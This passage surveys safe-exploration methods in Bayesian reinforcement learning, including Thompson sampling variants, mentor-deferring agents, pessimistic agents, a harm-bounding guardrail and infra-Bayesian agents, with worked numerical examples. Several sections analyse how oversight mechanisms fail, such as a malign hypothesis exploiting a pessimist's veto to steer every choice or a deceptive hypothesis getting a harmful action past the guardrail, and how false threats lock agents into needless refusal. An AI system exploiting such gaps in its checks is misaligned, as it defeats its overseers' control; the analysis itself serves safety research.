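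Sunehag and Hutter defend optimism as rational in a weaker sense than usual. Under the classical axioms, an agent that accepts a bet should reject the opposite bet, and this leads to a single Bayesian mixture. Sunehag and Hutter allow an agent to accept either side, because it learns a bet's outcome only by taking the bet. They also argue that optimism wastes less effort than exploring purely for information. If one option gives a reward between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, an information seeker might try the first because it is more uncertain. An optimist would not, because the first option's best case is worse than the second's worst case. It would choose an option with a reward between 0.2 and 0.85 over both.

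### Rules between sampling and optimism

Several algorithms combine random draws with optimism. In 2009, Asmuth, Li and colleagues proposed one for Markov decision processes, called "best of sampled set" (BOSS). A single draw from the posterior may underestimate what the agent can achieve, so BOSS draws several models. The resulting plan is then likely to be optimistic, which allows a guarantee on the number of poor decisions.

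In the simple version, the agent draws ten hypotheses and acts on the one with the highest value. If a rival to a dogma has a weight of 0.0099, the agent then acts on the rival in about 9.5% of periods, and the average wait before it first does so falls from about 46,000 steps to about 4,400. The chance of acting on the false promise also rises almost tenfold, to about 1% per period. With 1,000 draws, that chance is 63%, and the rule is close to full optimism.

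BOSS itself goes further by merging the models it has drawn, so that for each state and action the planner may use whichever model's prediction is most favourable. Suppose that under one model a bridge holds but the path beyond it leads nowhere, and under another the bridge collapses but the path leads to a treasure. Crossing is not optimal under either model, but it is under the merged one. If each model has a weight of 0.01, ten draws include both about 0.8% of the time. The weight of the hypotheses under which an action is optimal therefore no longer limits the chance that the agent takes it.

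Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, also draw several sets of transition probabilities and let the planner choose among them. They aim for a regret bound that holds in every Markov decision process of the class they consider, which a bound on Bayesian regret does not guarantee.

In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2021) addresses the same weakness, arguing that ordinary Thompson sampling does not explore new actions aggressively enough in some worlds. His agent still draws a single hypothesis, but at every step it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by an extra factor that grows with the best reward the hypothesis predicts, up to a cap. A hypothesis that predicts a higher reward thus gains weight until the data count against it.

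The effect on untested hypotheses is large. Suppose the factor is e^(0.01 · r), where r is the best predicted reward. In the two-hypothesis example, the true hypothesis predicts 0.9 and the dogma predicts 0.5, so odds of 100 to 1 against the truth become even after about 1,150 steps. In the lever example, the false promise predicts 1 and the truth predicts 0.5, so odds of 999 to 1 become even after about 1,380 steps. An agent that draws every 459 steps then has a 54% chance of having pulled the lever by its fourth draw, compared with 0.4% under ordinary Thompson sampling. Under this rule, a false promise needs little prior weight because it gains weight for as long as the agent leaves it untested.

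### When sampling learns faster than optimism

Optimistic agents can also learn more slowly than agents that sample. Osband and Van Roy (2016) explain how in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* They study Markov decision processes that restart after every episode of H steps. At the start of each episode, a posterior-sampling agent draws one model, while an optimistic agent chooses the most favourable model from a confidence set of all models still plausible given the data.

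Regret in an episode is the sum of two differences:

(best value in the true model − best value in the chosen model) + (best value in the chosen model − value the agent really gets)

For an optimist, the first difference is never positive as long as the confidence set contains the true model. For a sampling agent, it is 0 on average because the true and sampled models have the same distribution given the data. The bounds on Bayesian regret rely on this matching property. The second difference, the agent's disappointment, shrinks as the agent learns.

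The matching property needs a correct prior, meaning that the true world is drawn from the prior. In the two-hypothesis example, the dogma has a best value of 0.5 and a weight of 0.99, while the hopeful hypothesis has a best value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.01, so the sampled model's best value averages 0.504. If the true world were drawn from the prior, its best value would have the same average. But if the hopeful hypothesis is always true, the first difference averages about 0.4 until the agent tests the dogma, and no disappointing rewards reveal the gap. An optimist does not need a correct prior, since it chooses the hopeful hypothesis at once.

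Osband and Van Roy prove that posterior sampling with a correct prior has at most about twice the regret bound of any optimistic algorithm whose proof uses these two differences, including algorithms not yet invented. The confidence set appears only in the proof for posterior sampling, so the agent doesn't need to construct it. An optimistic agent uses its confidence set to choose actions, so a loose set makes it behave worse.

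Existing confidence sets are often loose because they treat each state separately. In one of Osband and Van Roy's examples, every episode leads at random to one of many states, half of which give a reward of 1 and half a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.5. Suppose there are 100 such states, the agent has seen each about ten times, and it models the rewards as having noise with a standard deviation of 1. Its estimate for each state then has a standard deviation of about 0.32. An optimistic agent that adds one standard deviation to every estimate puts the average reward at about 0.82. It is planning for a world in which all 100 estimates are at least 0.32 too low, which has a posterior probability of around 10^−80. A sampling agent's errors mostly cancel across states, so its estimate of the average is usually between 0.47 and 0.53.

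Osband and Van Roy tested the consequences on a chain of N states with episodes of N steps. Moving right at every step is the only policy with a positive expected reward, and undirected exploration needs on the order of 2^N episodes to find it. They ran chains of 2 to 100 states with ten random seeds and up to ten million episodes each. Learning time grew roughly as N^5 for the optimistic algorithm UCRL2 and as N^3 for posterior sampling, close to what they had predicted. Posterior sampling learned the best policy in every run.

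The chains were very unlike typical draws from the agent's prior, so these results suggest that posterior sampling can tolerate some error in the prior. But that prior was deliberately vague and did not strongly predict good or bad outcomes, and because the environment restarted after every episode, a failed trial wasted at most N steps. The experiments therefore give no evidence about dogmatic priors or traps.

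Osband and Van Roy also suspected that an optimist with tight confidence sets would need too much computation. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) soon weakened that argument with an optimistic algorithm that plans by ordinary dynamic programming. For long enough runs, it achieves the √(H·S·A·T) regret rate that Osband and Van Roy had conjectured for posterior sampling. The slow learning thus comes from particular confidence sets, not from optimism itself. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) still repeats the older argument against optimism, that loose confidence sets around transition probabilities lead to very poor regret even when the agent already knows the transitions.

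## Ways to limit what a sampled hypothesis can do

An agent that relies only on its own beliefs can't escape every false threat without also falling for false promises. Some proposals address this by giving the agent a mentor, a person or existing system that already acts safely. Others require the most plausible hypotheses to agree before the agent acts. Both approaches can prevent harm from false promises, but some versions bring back the lock-in of the dogmatic prior.

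### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues proved that agents that try everything end up either destroyed or unable to destroy themselves. They then designed an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. At any step, Mentee may defer to a mentor, who then chooses the action. At all other steps, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. Mentee has separate beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy, and it updates its beliefs about the policy only when the mentor acts.

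Cohen and colleagues argue against letting the agent explore while a mentor watches and can object, because the mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complex and unfamiliar. The mentor might then not recognise the danger if the agent began the sequence.

Mentee decides when to defer much as Inq decides when to explore. For every number of steps m, it calculates the expected information gain G, about both the environment and the mentor, from following the mentor for m steps. It does this for a stretch starting now and for stretches that would have started at each of the previous m − 1 steps, so mentoring tends to continue once it has begun. Each calculation adds

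1/(m²(m + 1)) · min(1, c · G/m)

to the probability of deferring, where c is a constant that the designer chooses. The m terms for each length add up to at most 1/(m(m + 1)), and these limits add up to 1 over all lengths.

In the two-hypothesis example, the false dogma has a weight of 0.9901. If Mentee is sure that its mentor would deviate, a single mentored step would settle which hypothesis is true, so the expected information gain is about 0.056 nats. With c = 1, the one-step term alone gives a 2.8% chance of deferring at each step, so Mentee defers within about 36 steps on average. The mentor then deviates and the reward refutes the dogma. Thompson sampling needs about 46,000 steps.

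Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems about Mentee. Both assume that the agent's classes contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the effective horizon stays bounded.

- The probability of deferring goes to 0. As with BayesExp, there is only a finite amount to learn, and steady deferring would eventually exceed it.
- In the long run, the value of Mentee's policy is at least the value of the mentor's. Once the mentor has nothing left to teach, Mentee correctly predicts the results of both policies, and it chooses the one with the higher predicted value.

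Neither theorem makes Mentee's own actions safe, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the false promise in the lever example has a weight of 0.6. The mentor knows the promise is false and never pulls the lever. But Mentee's beliefs about the mentor and about the environment are independent, so it doesn't treat the mentor's behaviour as evidence against the promise. Mentee values pulling at 0.6 and staying at 0.5, so it pulls at the first step it controls. The second theorem still holds after the pull, because the mentor could earn nothing from then on either.

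Lock-in also returns if the mentor shares the agent's caution, because a mentor who always obeys the dogma never produces evidence against it. Mentee soon expects to learn nothing from deferring and earns 0.5 per step forever, which is all the theorem guarantees.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each dispenser was at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 per step. Each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap. Entering a trap gave a reward of −30 at every later step, and each of those steps cancelled the average gain from 40 steps on a dispenser. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. As in the earlier maze tests, the agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and planned 6 steps ahead.

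On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its own mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The other agents kept exploring until they fell into traps.

The result shows that a weak mentor can be enough, since this one did nothing except avoid traps. But Mentee was the only agent with a mentor who knew where the traps were, so it is unsurprising that it outperformed the other three. The comparison also left out a Bayes-optimal agent without a mentor, which might have avoided many traps through its own caution. The mentor's random walk covered the grid, so the experiment didn't test a mentor who never tries the best action.

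### Delegating only the doubtful actions

Like Mentee, the agent in Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) can hand a step to a mentor, whom she calls the advisor. Each of its hypotheses describes both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. The advisor's behaviour is the agent's main evidence about which actions are safe, whereas Mentee does not treat the mentor's behaviour as evidence about the environment.

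Kosoy requires the mentor to be "ε-sane". An ε-sane mentor never takes an action that lowers the best long-run average reward the agent can still reach, so it never enters a trap. In every state, there is also at least one long-run optimal action that it takes with probability above ε. This standard is modest enough that, in a problem with five slot machines and no traps, a mentor who plays at random is sane for any ε below 0.2. An agent that always delegated to such a mentor could do very badly.

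The agent starts with equal weights on N hypotheses and works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts a policy that is optimal under it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action. If so, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates the step.
3. After each observation, it updates the weights and permanently discards every hypothesis whose weight is below a threshold.

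If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis partway through an interval, it stops following that hypothesis immediately, unlike under the effective-horizon rule. For the rest of the interval, the agent takes only actions that are safe under all remaining hypotheses, and delegates when no such action exists.

As long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, the agent never takes an action that leads into a trap, because the true hypothesis assigns zero probability to the mentor taking such an action. Sampling a deceptive hypothesis can therefore only make the agent ask the mentor.

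Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the dogma and its rival, and discards a hypothesis when its probability falls below 0.05. When it samples the rival, it wants to deviate, but a sane mentor would never do that if the dogma were true, so the agent delegates to the mentor. If the rival is true and the mentor deviates 10% of the time, the mentor deviates after ten requests on average, which refutes the dogma and prevents lock-in. If the dogma is true, the mentor never deviates, and the agent avoids ruin. Each time the mentor obeys the dogma, the odds of the rival fall by a tenth, so the agent discards the rival after 28 requests. Some risk of lock-in remains, because even if the rival is true, the mentor has about a 5% chance of obeying 28 times in a row.

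The same mechanism limits the number of requests to the mentor. When the agent delegates, at least one remaining hypothesis predicts that the mentor would never take the action, while the sampled hypothesis gives it a probability above ε. The agent therefore gains a minimum amount of information from watching the mentor, and it can gain only ln N nats in total.

Kosoy measures regret against the best policy from the first step, so losses from traps count. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the regret in every hypothesis's world is below

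C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (b + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

if γ is close enough to 1. Here A is the number of actions, b reflects how much a mistake that isn't fatal can cost, and C is a constant. If the designer raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999999, the effective horizon grows from 459 steps to about 4.6 million. The bound on regret then shrinks to a tenth, and the bound on delegations grows roughly tenfold, so the mentor handles a much smaller share of the steps.

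This is the strongest guarantee among the proposals here, but it holds in a narrow setting. It requires Markov decision processes with finitely many states and a finite list of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, the bound falls below 1 only when 1 − γ is below 10^−36, even if all the other factors equal 1. The designer also has to set the threshold and the interval length in advance for one particular discount factor. Every hypothesis has to include a sane mentor, so the theorem doesn't cover a mentor who sometimes enters traps.

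### Acting on the worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the finite list and the Markov assumption. Their agent selects hypotheses in descending order of posterior weight until they hold more than a fraction β of the total. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value among them, whereas Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent uses the best case.

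Such an agent rarely tries anything new, so it too has a mentor, and it uses Thompson sampling to decide when to defer to the mentor. At each step, the agent samples one hypothesis about the environment and one about the mentor's policy, then calculates how much reward the sampled policy would get in the sampled environment. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is 0. The sampled hypotheses therefore only affect whether the agent defers.

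As with Mentee, the probability of deferring goes to 0 and the agent's long-run value is at least the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter add a safety theorem. Take any event E that a program within certain limits of time and memory can recognise. If E has never happened, the probability that the agent itself ever causes it for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of a particular false hypothesis. Under μ_E, the world behaves exactly like the true one until E happens, and from then on every reward is 0. While E hasn't happened, μ_E and the truth predict the same percepts, so their weights keep the same ratio. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the heaviest hypotheses, and the worst-case value of causing E is 0. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor.

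This is the same construction as the dogmatic prior, with the event E in place of a departure from a fixed policy. The designer doesn't have to know what E is, because the class contains a hypothesis like μ_E for every event of this kind, including disasters nobody has thought of. It also contains one for every harmless or useful event that hasn't happened yet.

The bound requires extreme pessimism. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.01, and describing E takes 20 extra bits, so μ_E has about a millionth of that weight. To keep the risk near 1%, β has to be about 1 − 10^−10. The set then includes every hypothesis with a weight above one in ten billion, and any one of them can rule out an action. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act at first, which would usually raise the true hypothesis's weight before the agent takes over. They also mention a 2003 experiment by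 Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Pessimism can restore lock-in even when the false threat has much less weight than under the dogmatic prior. If the weights in the two-hypothesis example are reversed, the true hypothesis has 0.9901 and the false threat has 0.0099. A Bayes-optimal agent then values deviation at 0.89 and deviates at once. A pessimist with β = 0.95 also deviates at once, because its set contains only the true hypothesis. With β = 0.995, the set includes the threat, so deviation is worth 0 in the worst case and the pessimist obeys. As with the dogmatic prior, the lock-in is permanent unless the mentor breaks it.

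The mentor may deviate despite the threat. Suppose the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2, and the agent assigns a combined weight of 0.1 to mentor policies that deviate. The agent then defers at about 2% of steps. If the mentor deviates, the reward of 0.9 shows that the threat was false. If the mentor never deviates, the agent gradually stops expecting it to and stops deferring.

A malign hypothesis could exploit the veto by predicting ruin from every action except one. It could then control every choice, whereas under Thompson sampling it would control only the small share given by its weight. It would need only to be in the set and to limit its false predictions to untried actions.

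The agent can still outperform its mentor with actions that have precedents. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½. For any β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. An outside observer therefore eventually becomes 99% certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen if the mentor made them all. That event has no precedent either, yet with β close to 1 the agent probably doesn't cause it. Both results can hold because the mentor can happen to make the choice that convinces the observer. The safety theorem covers the action that completes an event, but not the agent's earlier actions that made it likely.

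### Requiring agreement about the mentor

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same caution to an agent that only imitates a mentor. The agent has no rewards, and its hypotheses are models of what the mentor would do. At each step it considers the models with the highest posterior weights. The number of models depends on a parameter α. The agent's probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action, and it asks the mentor with the remaining probability. Suppose three models give action A probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and give action B the rest. The agent then takes A with probability 0.5, takes B with probability 0.1, and asks the mentor with probability 0.4.

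If the true model is in the set, the imitator never takes an action without asking with a higher probability than the mentor would. Including the steps where it asks the mentor to act, the total probability of an action is at most 1 + θ times the mentor's, where θ is the probability of asking. A deceptive model therefore can't introduce an action the mentor would never take, and can only cause disagreement that leads the imitator to ask. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

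The bounds on how often the imitator asks are finite but very large. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true model stays in the set with a probability of at least 99%, but the bound on the expected sum of the cubed asking probabilities is about 5 × 10^15. A further theorem limits how likely the imitator is to cause a disaster that the mentor is very unlikely to cause. With these numbers, that limit is below 1 only if the mentor's probability of causing the disaster is under about 10^−73,000. The theorems show that such an imitator is possible in an environment that never restarts, but not that it would be practical.

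A simulation gave much better figures. The mentor was a travel agent choosing restaurant features for three demanding clients, and the imitator considered about half a million models. Over 20 runs, the imitator consulted the mentor an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left.

The number of questions the imitator asks depends on whether false models err at the same steps. If a model wrongly predicts an unusual action at some step and assigns zero probability to the ordinary one, the imitator has to ask the mentor at that step, and the answer refutes the model. A thousand such models require a thousand questions if each errs at a different step, but only one if they all err at the same step. Cohen and colleagues describe both extremes in the imitation paper, and their worst-case bounds have to allow for models that all err at different steps.

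When the true model is missing from the set, the effect reverses. Suppose the set holds 20 models and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rating a given dangerous action as safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 models make this error is 10^−20. If the errors always occur together, the chance is 10%, and agreement among the 20 models is no better evidence than one model's rating. Under the malign prior argument, errors could coincide because simulated beings in different universes would all wait for the same important decisions. Cohen and colleagues note that their assumption that the class contains the true model is often unrealistic, and they leave open the case where it contains only an approximately correct one.

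An imitator can't get stuck on a false threat because it doesn't weigh rewards, but it copies all its mentor's habits, including any obedience to the dogma.

### Bounding the chance of harm

A designer could also let a Thompson-sampling agent choose actions and block the dangerous ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from a proposed action and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. Averaging the estimate over hypotheses isn't safe, because the others may outweigh the true one. Using the estimate from the most alarming hypothesis is safe but ignores how plausible that hypothesis is.

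Their compromise is to find the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm, and to use its prediction as the bound. Suppose the truth has a weight of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.02, while a false hypothesis has a weight of 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.5. The products are 0.018 and 0.05, so the bound is 0.5. Once more data reduce the false hypothesis's weight to 0.03, the products are about 0.019 and 0.015, and the bound falls to the true value of 0.02.

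Once the true hypothesis has the largest weight, the bound is never too low, because a hypothesis with less weight can be selected only if it predicts a higher probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis eventually has the largest weight if the class contains it and the data are independent samples from one fixed distribution. Before then, the bound can be too low. For example, suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.9, while another has a weight of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.11. The second is selected because its weight times its harm probability is larger (0.099 against 0.09), so the bound is 0.11 even though the true probability is 0.9.

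An acting agent's data are usually not independent samples. Bengio and colleagues treat dependent data separately, with bounds that hold only with some probability. A deceptive hypothesis about an untried action can keep its weight indefinitely and prevent a correct warning from affecting the bound. For example, the deceptive hypothesis might have a weight of 0.999 and predict harm with probability 0.002, while the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.001 and predicts certain harm. Weight times harm probability is then about 0.002 for the deceptive hypothesis and 0.001 for the true one, so the bound is the deceptive hypothesis's harm probability, 0.002, and the guardrail may allow the action.

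A false hypothesis can more easily block a safe action than get a harmful one approved. If an action has no chance of harm under the true hypothesis, the product of that hypothesis's weight and its predicted chance of harm is 0, so any other hypothesis that predicts harm sets the bound, however small its weight. If that hypothesis predicts certain harm, the guardrail rejects the action, and the agent never sees the evidence that would disprove the warning. For example, when a false hypothesis with weight 0.01 predicts certain harm, the guardrail rejects an action that has no chance of harm under the true hypothesis but approves one that has a 2% chance.

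The table applies four of the rules to a weak false threat and a strong false promise. In every row with a mentor, the mentor is sane and knows the environment.

| Rule | False threat, weight 0.01 (deviating really pays 0.9, obeying 0.5) | False promise, weight 0.6 (pulling really ends all reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee, acting for itself | Deviates at once | Pulls at once |
| Kosoy's delegation, threshold 0.005 | Asks, and refutes the threat once the mentor deviates | Asks until the promise has lost its weight, and never pulls |
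| Pessimism, β = 0.995 | Obeys until it asks and the mentor deviates | Never pulls |
| Thompson sampling with the harm bound | Obeys for ever | Never pulls |

Under the rules that handle both cases, the agent asks a mentor about the particular action in doubt. Under the harm bound, the agent has no mentor to ask, so it can't tell a false warning from a true one.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

All these guarantees require the agent's hypothesis class to contain the true environment. In 2020, Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism for agents whose class does not contain it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world's behaviour unspecified by allowing a set of probability distributions without assigning weights to them. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set. It can still average over ordinary hypotheses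 where it has grounds for assigning probabilities.

Planning for the worst case can make an agent abandon its plan without good reason. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 under one distribution and 0.1 under another, and tails gives a reward of 1. After heads, action A gives a reward of 0.6 under the first distribution and 0 under the second, while action B gives 0.2 under both. Before the toss, the worst-case expected reward is 0.64 for planning to take A and 0.28 for planning to take B, so the agent plans A. If it considered only what can happen after heads, the worst-case reward would be 0 for A and 0.2 for B, so it would switch to B.

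The infra-Bayesian update prevents this change of plan. When an observation rules out a branch of the future, the agent keeps that branch's expected reward as an offset attached to each distribution. After heads, the offsets are 0.1 and 0.9, so the agent still compares 0.64 with 0.28. Cohen and Hutter's pessimist doesn't keep these offsets, so it could change its plan in a case like this.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues describe what they call the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent, for problems in which the state never changes, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). When its set contained only one distribution, the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory requires.

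In their next test, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism reset the odds of two slot machines at every step. The first machine's chance of paying 1 stayed between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would continue even if the first kept paying more, because a hostile mechanism could lower the first machine's odds as soon as the agent switched. Aryal and colleagues regard this as correct. But if the odds were fixed at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent would earn 0.3 less per step than it could, forever, as an agent with a dogmatic prior might. The Bayesian agents that did worse in this test had priors concentrated on a single pair of odds, and an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second machine.

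The experiment most relevant to Thompson sampling had two machines with payout chances of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, each play of the better machine also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to whether its world was risky, while the Bayesian agents had a prior that was either right or badly wrong.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent (prior probability of a risky world) | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
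|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian (none) | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian maximiser (99%) | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling (99%) | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian maximiser (1%) | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling (1%) | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian (none) | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian maximiser (1%) | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling (1%) | 1.5% | 1.6 |

With a wrong prior, random draws hardly helped, because Thompson sampling almost always drew a safe world and played the dangerous machine, as the maximiser did. Judging by the regret figures, each such play had about a 1% chance of catastrophe and runs lasted 100 steps, so these agents probably learned about the danger mainly by suffering a catastrophe. With a right prior, Thompson sampling played the dangerous machine three times in its median run, compared with once for each of the other two agents.

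The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian maximiser with the right prior. It had an advantage only when the prior was wrong by a factor of 99. When most worlds were safe, it played the worse machine on 99 of 100 steps in the median run. It gave up 39.6, more than the roughly 15 per run that a 1.5% catastrophe rate would lose even if each catastrophe took away the full 1,000. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this sacrifice of reward, and add that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time. The catastrophe was also a single large loss after which the agent could continue, so the experiment didn't test a trap that ends all later reward.
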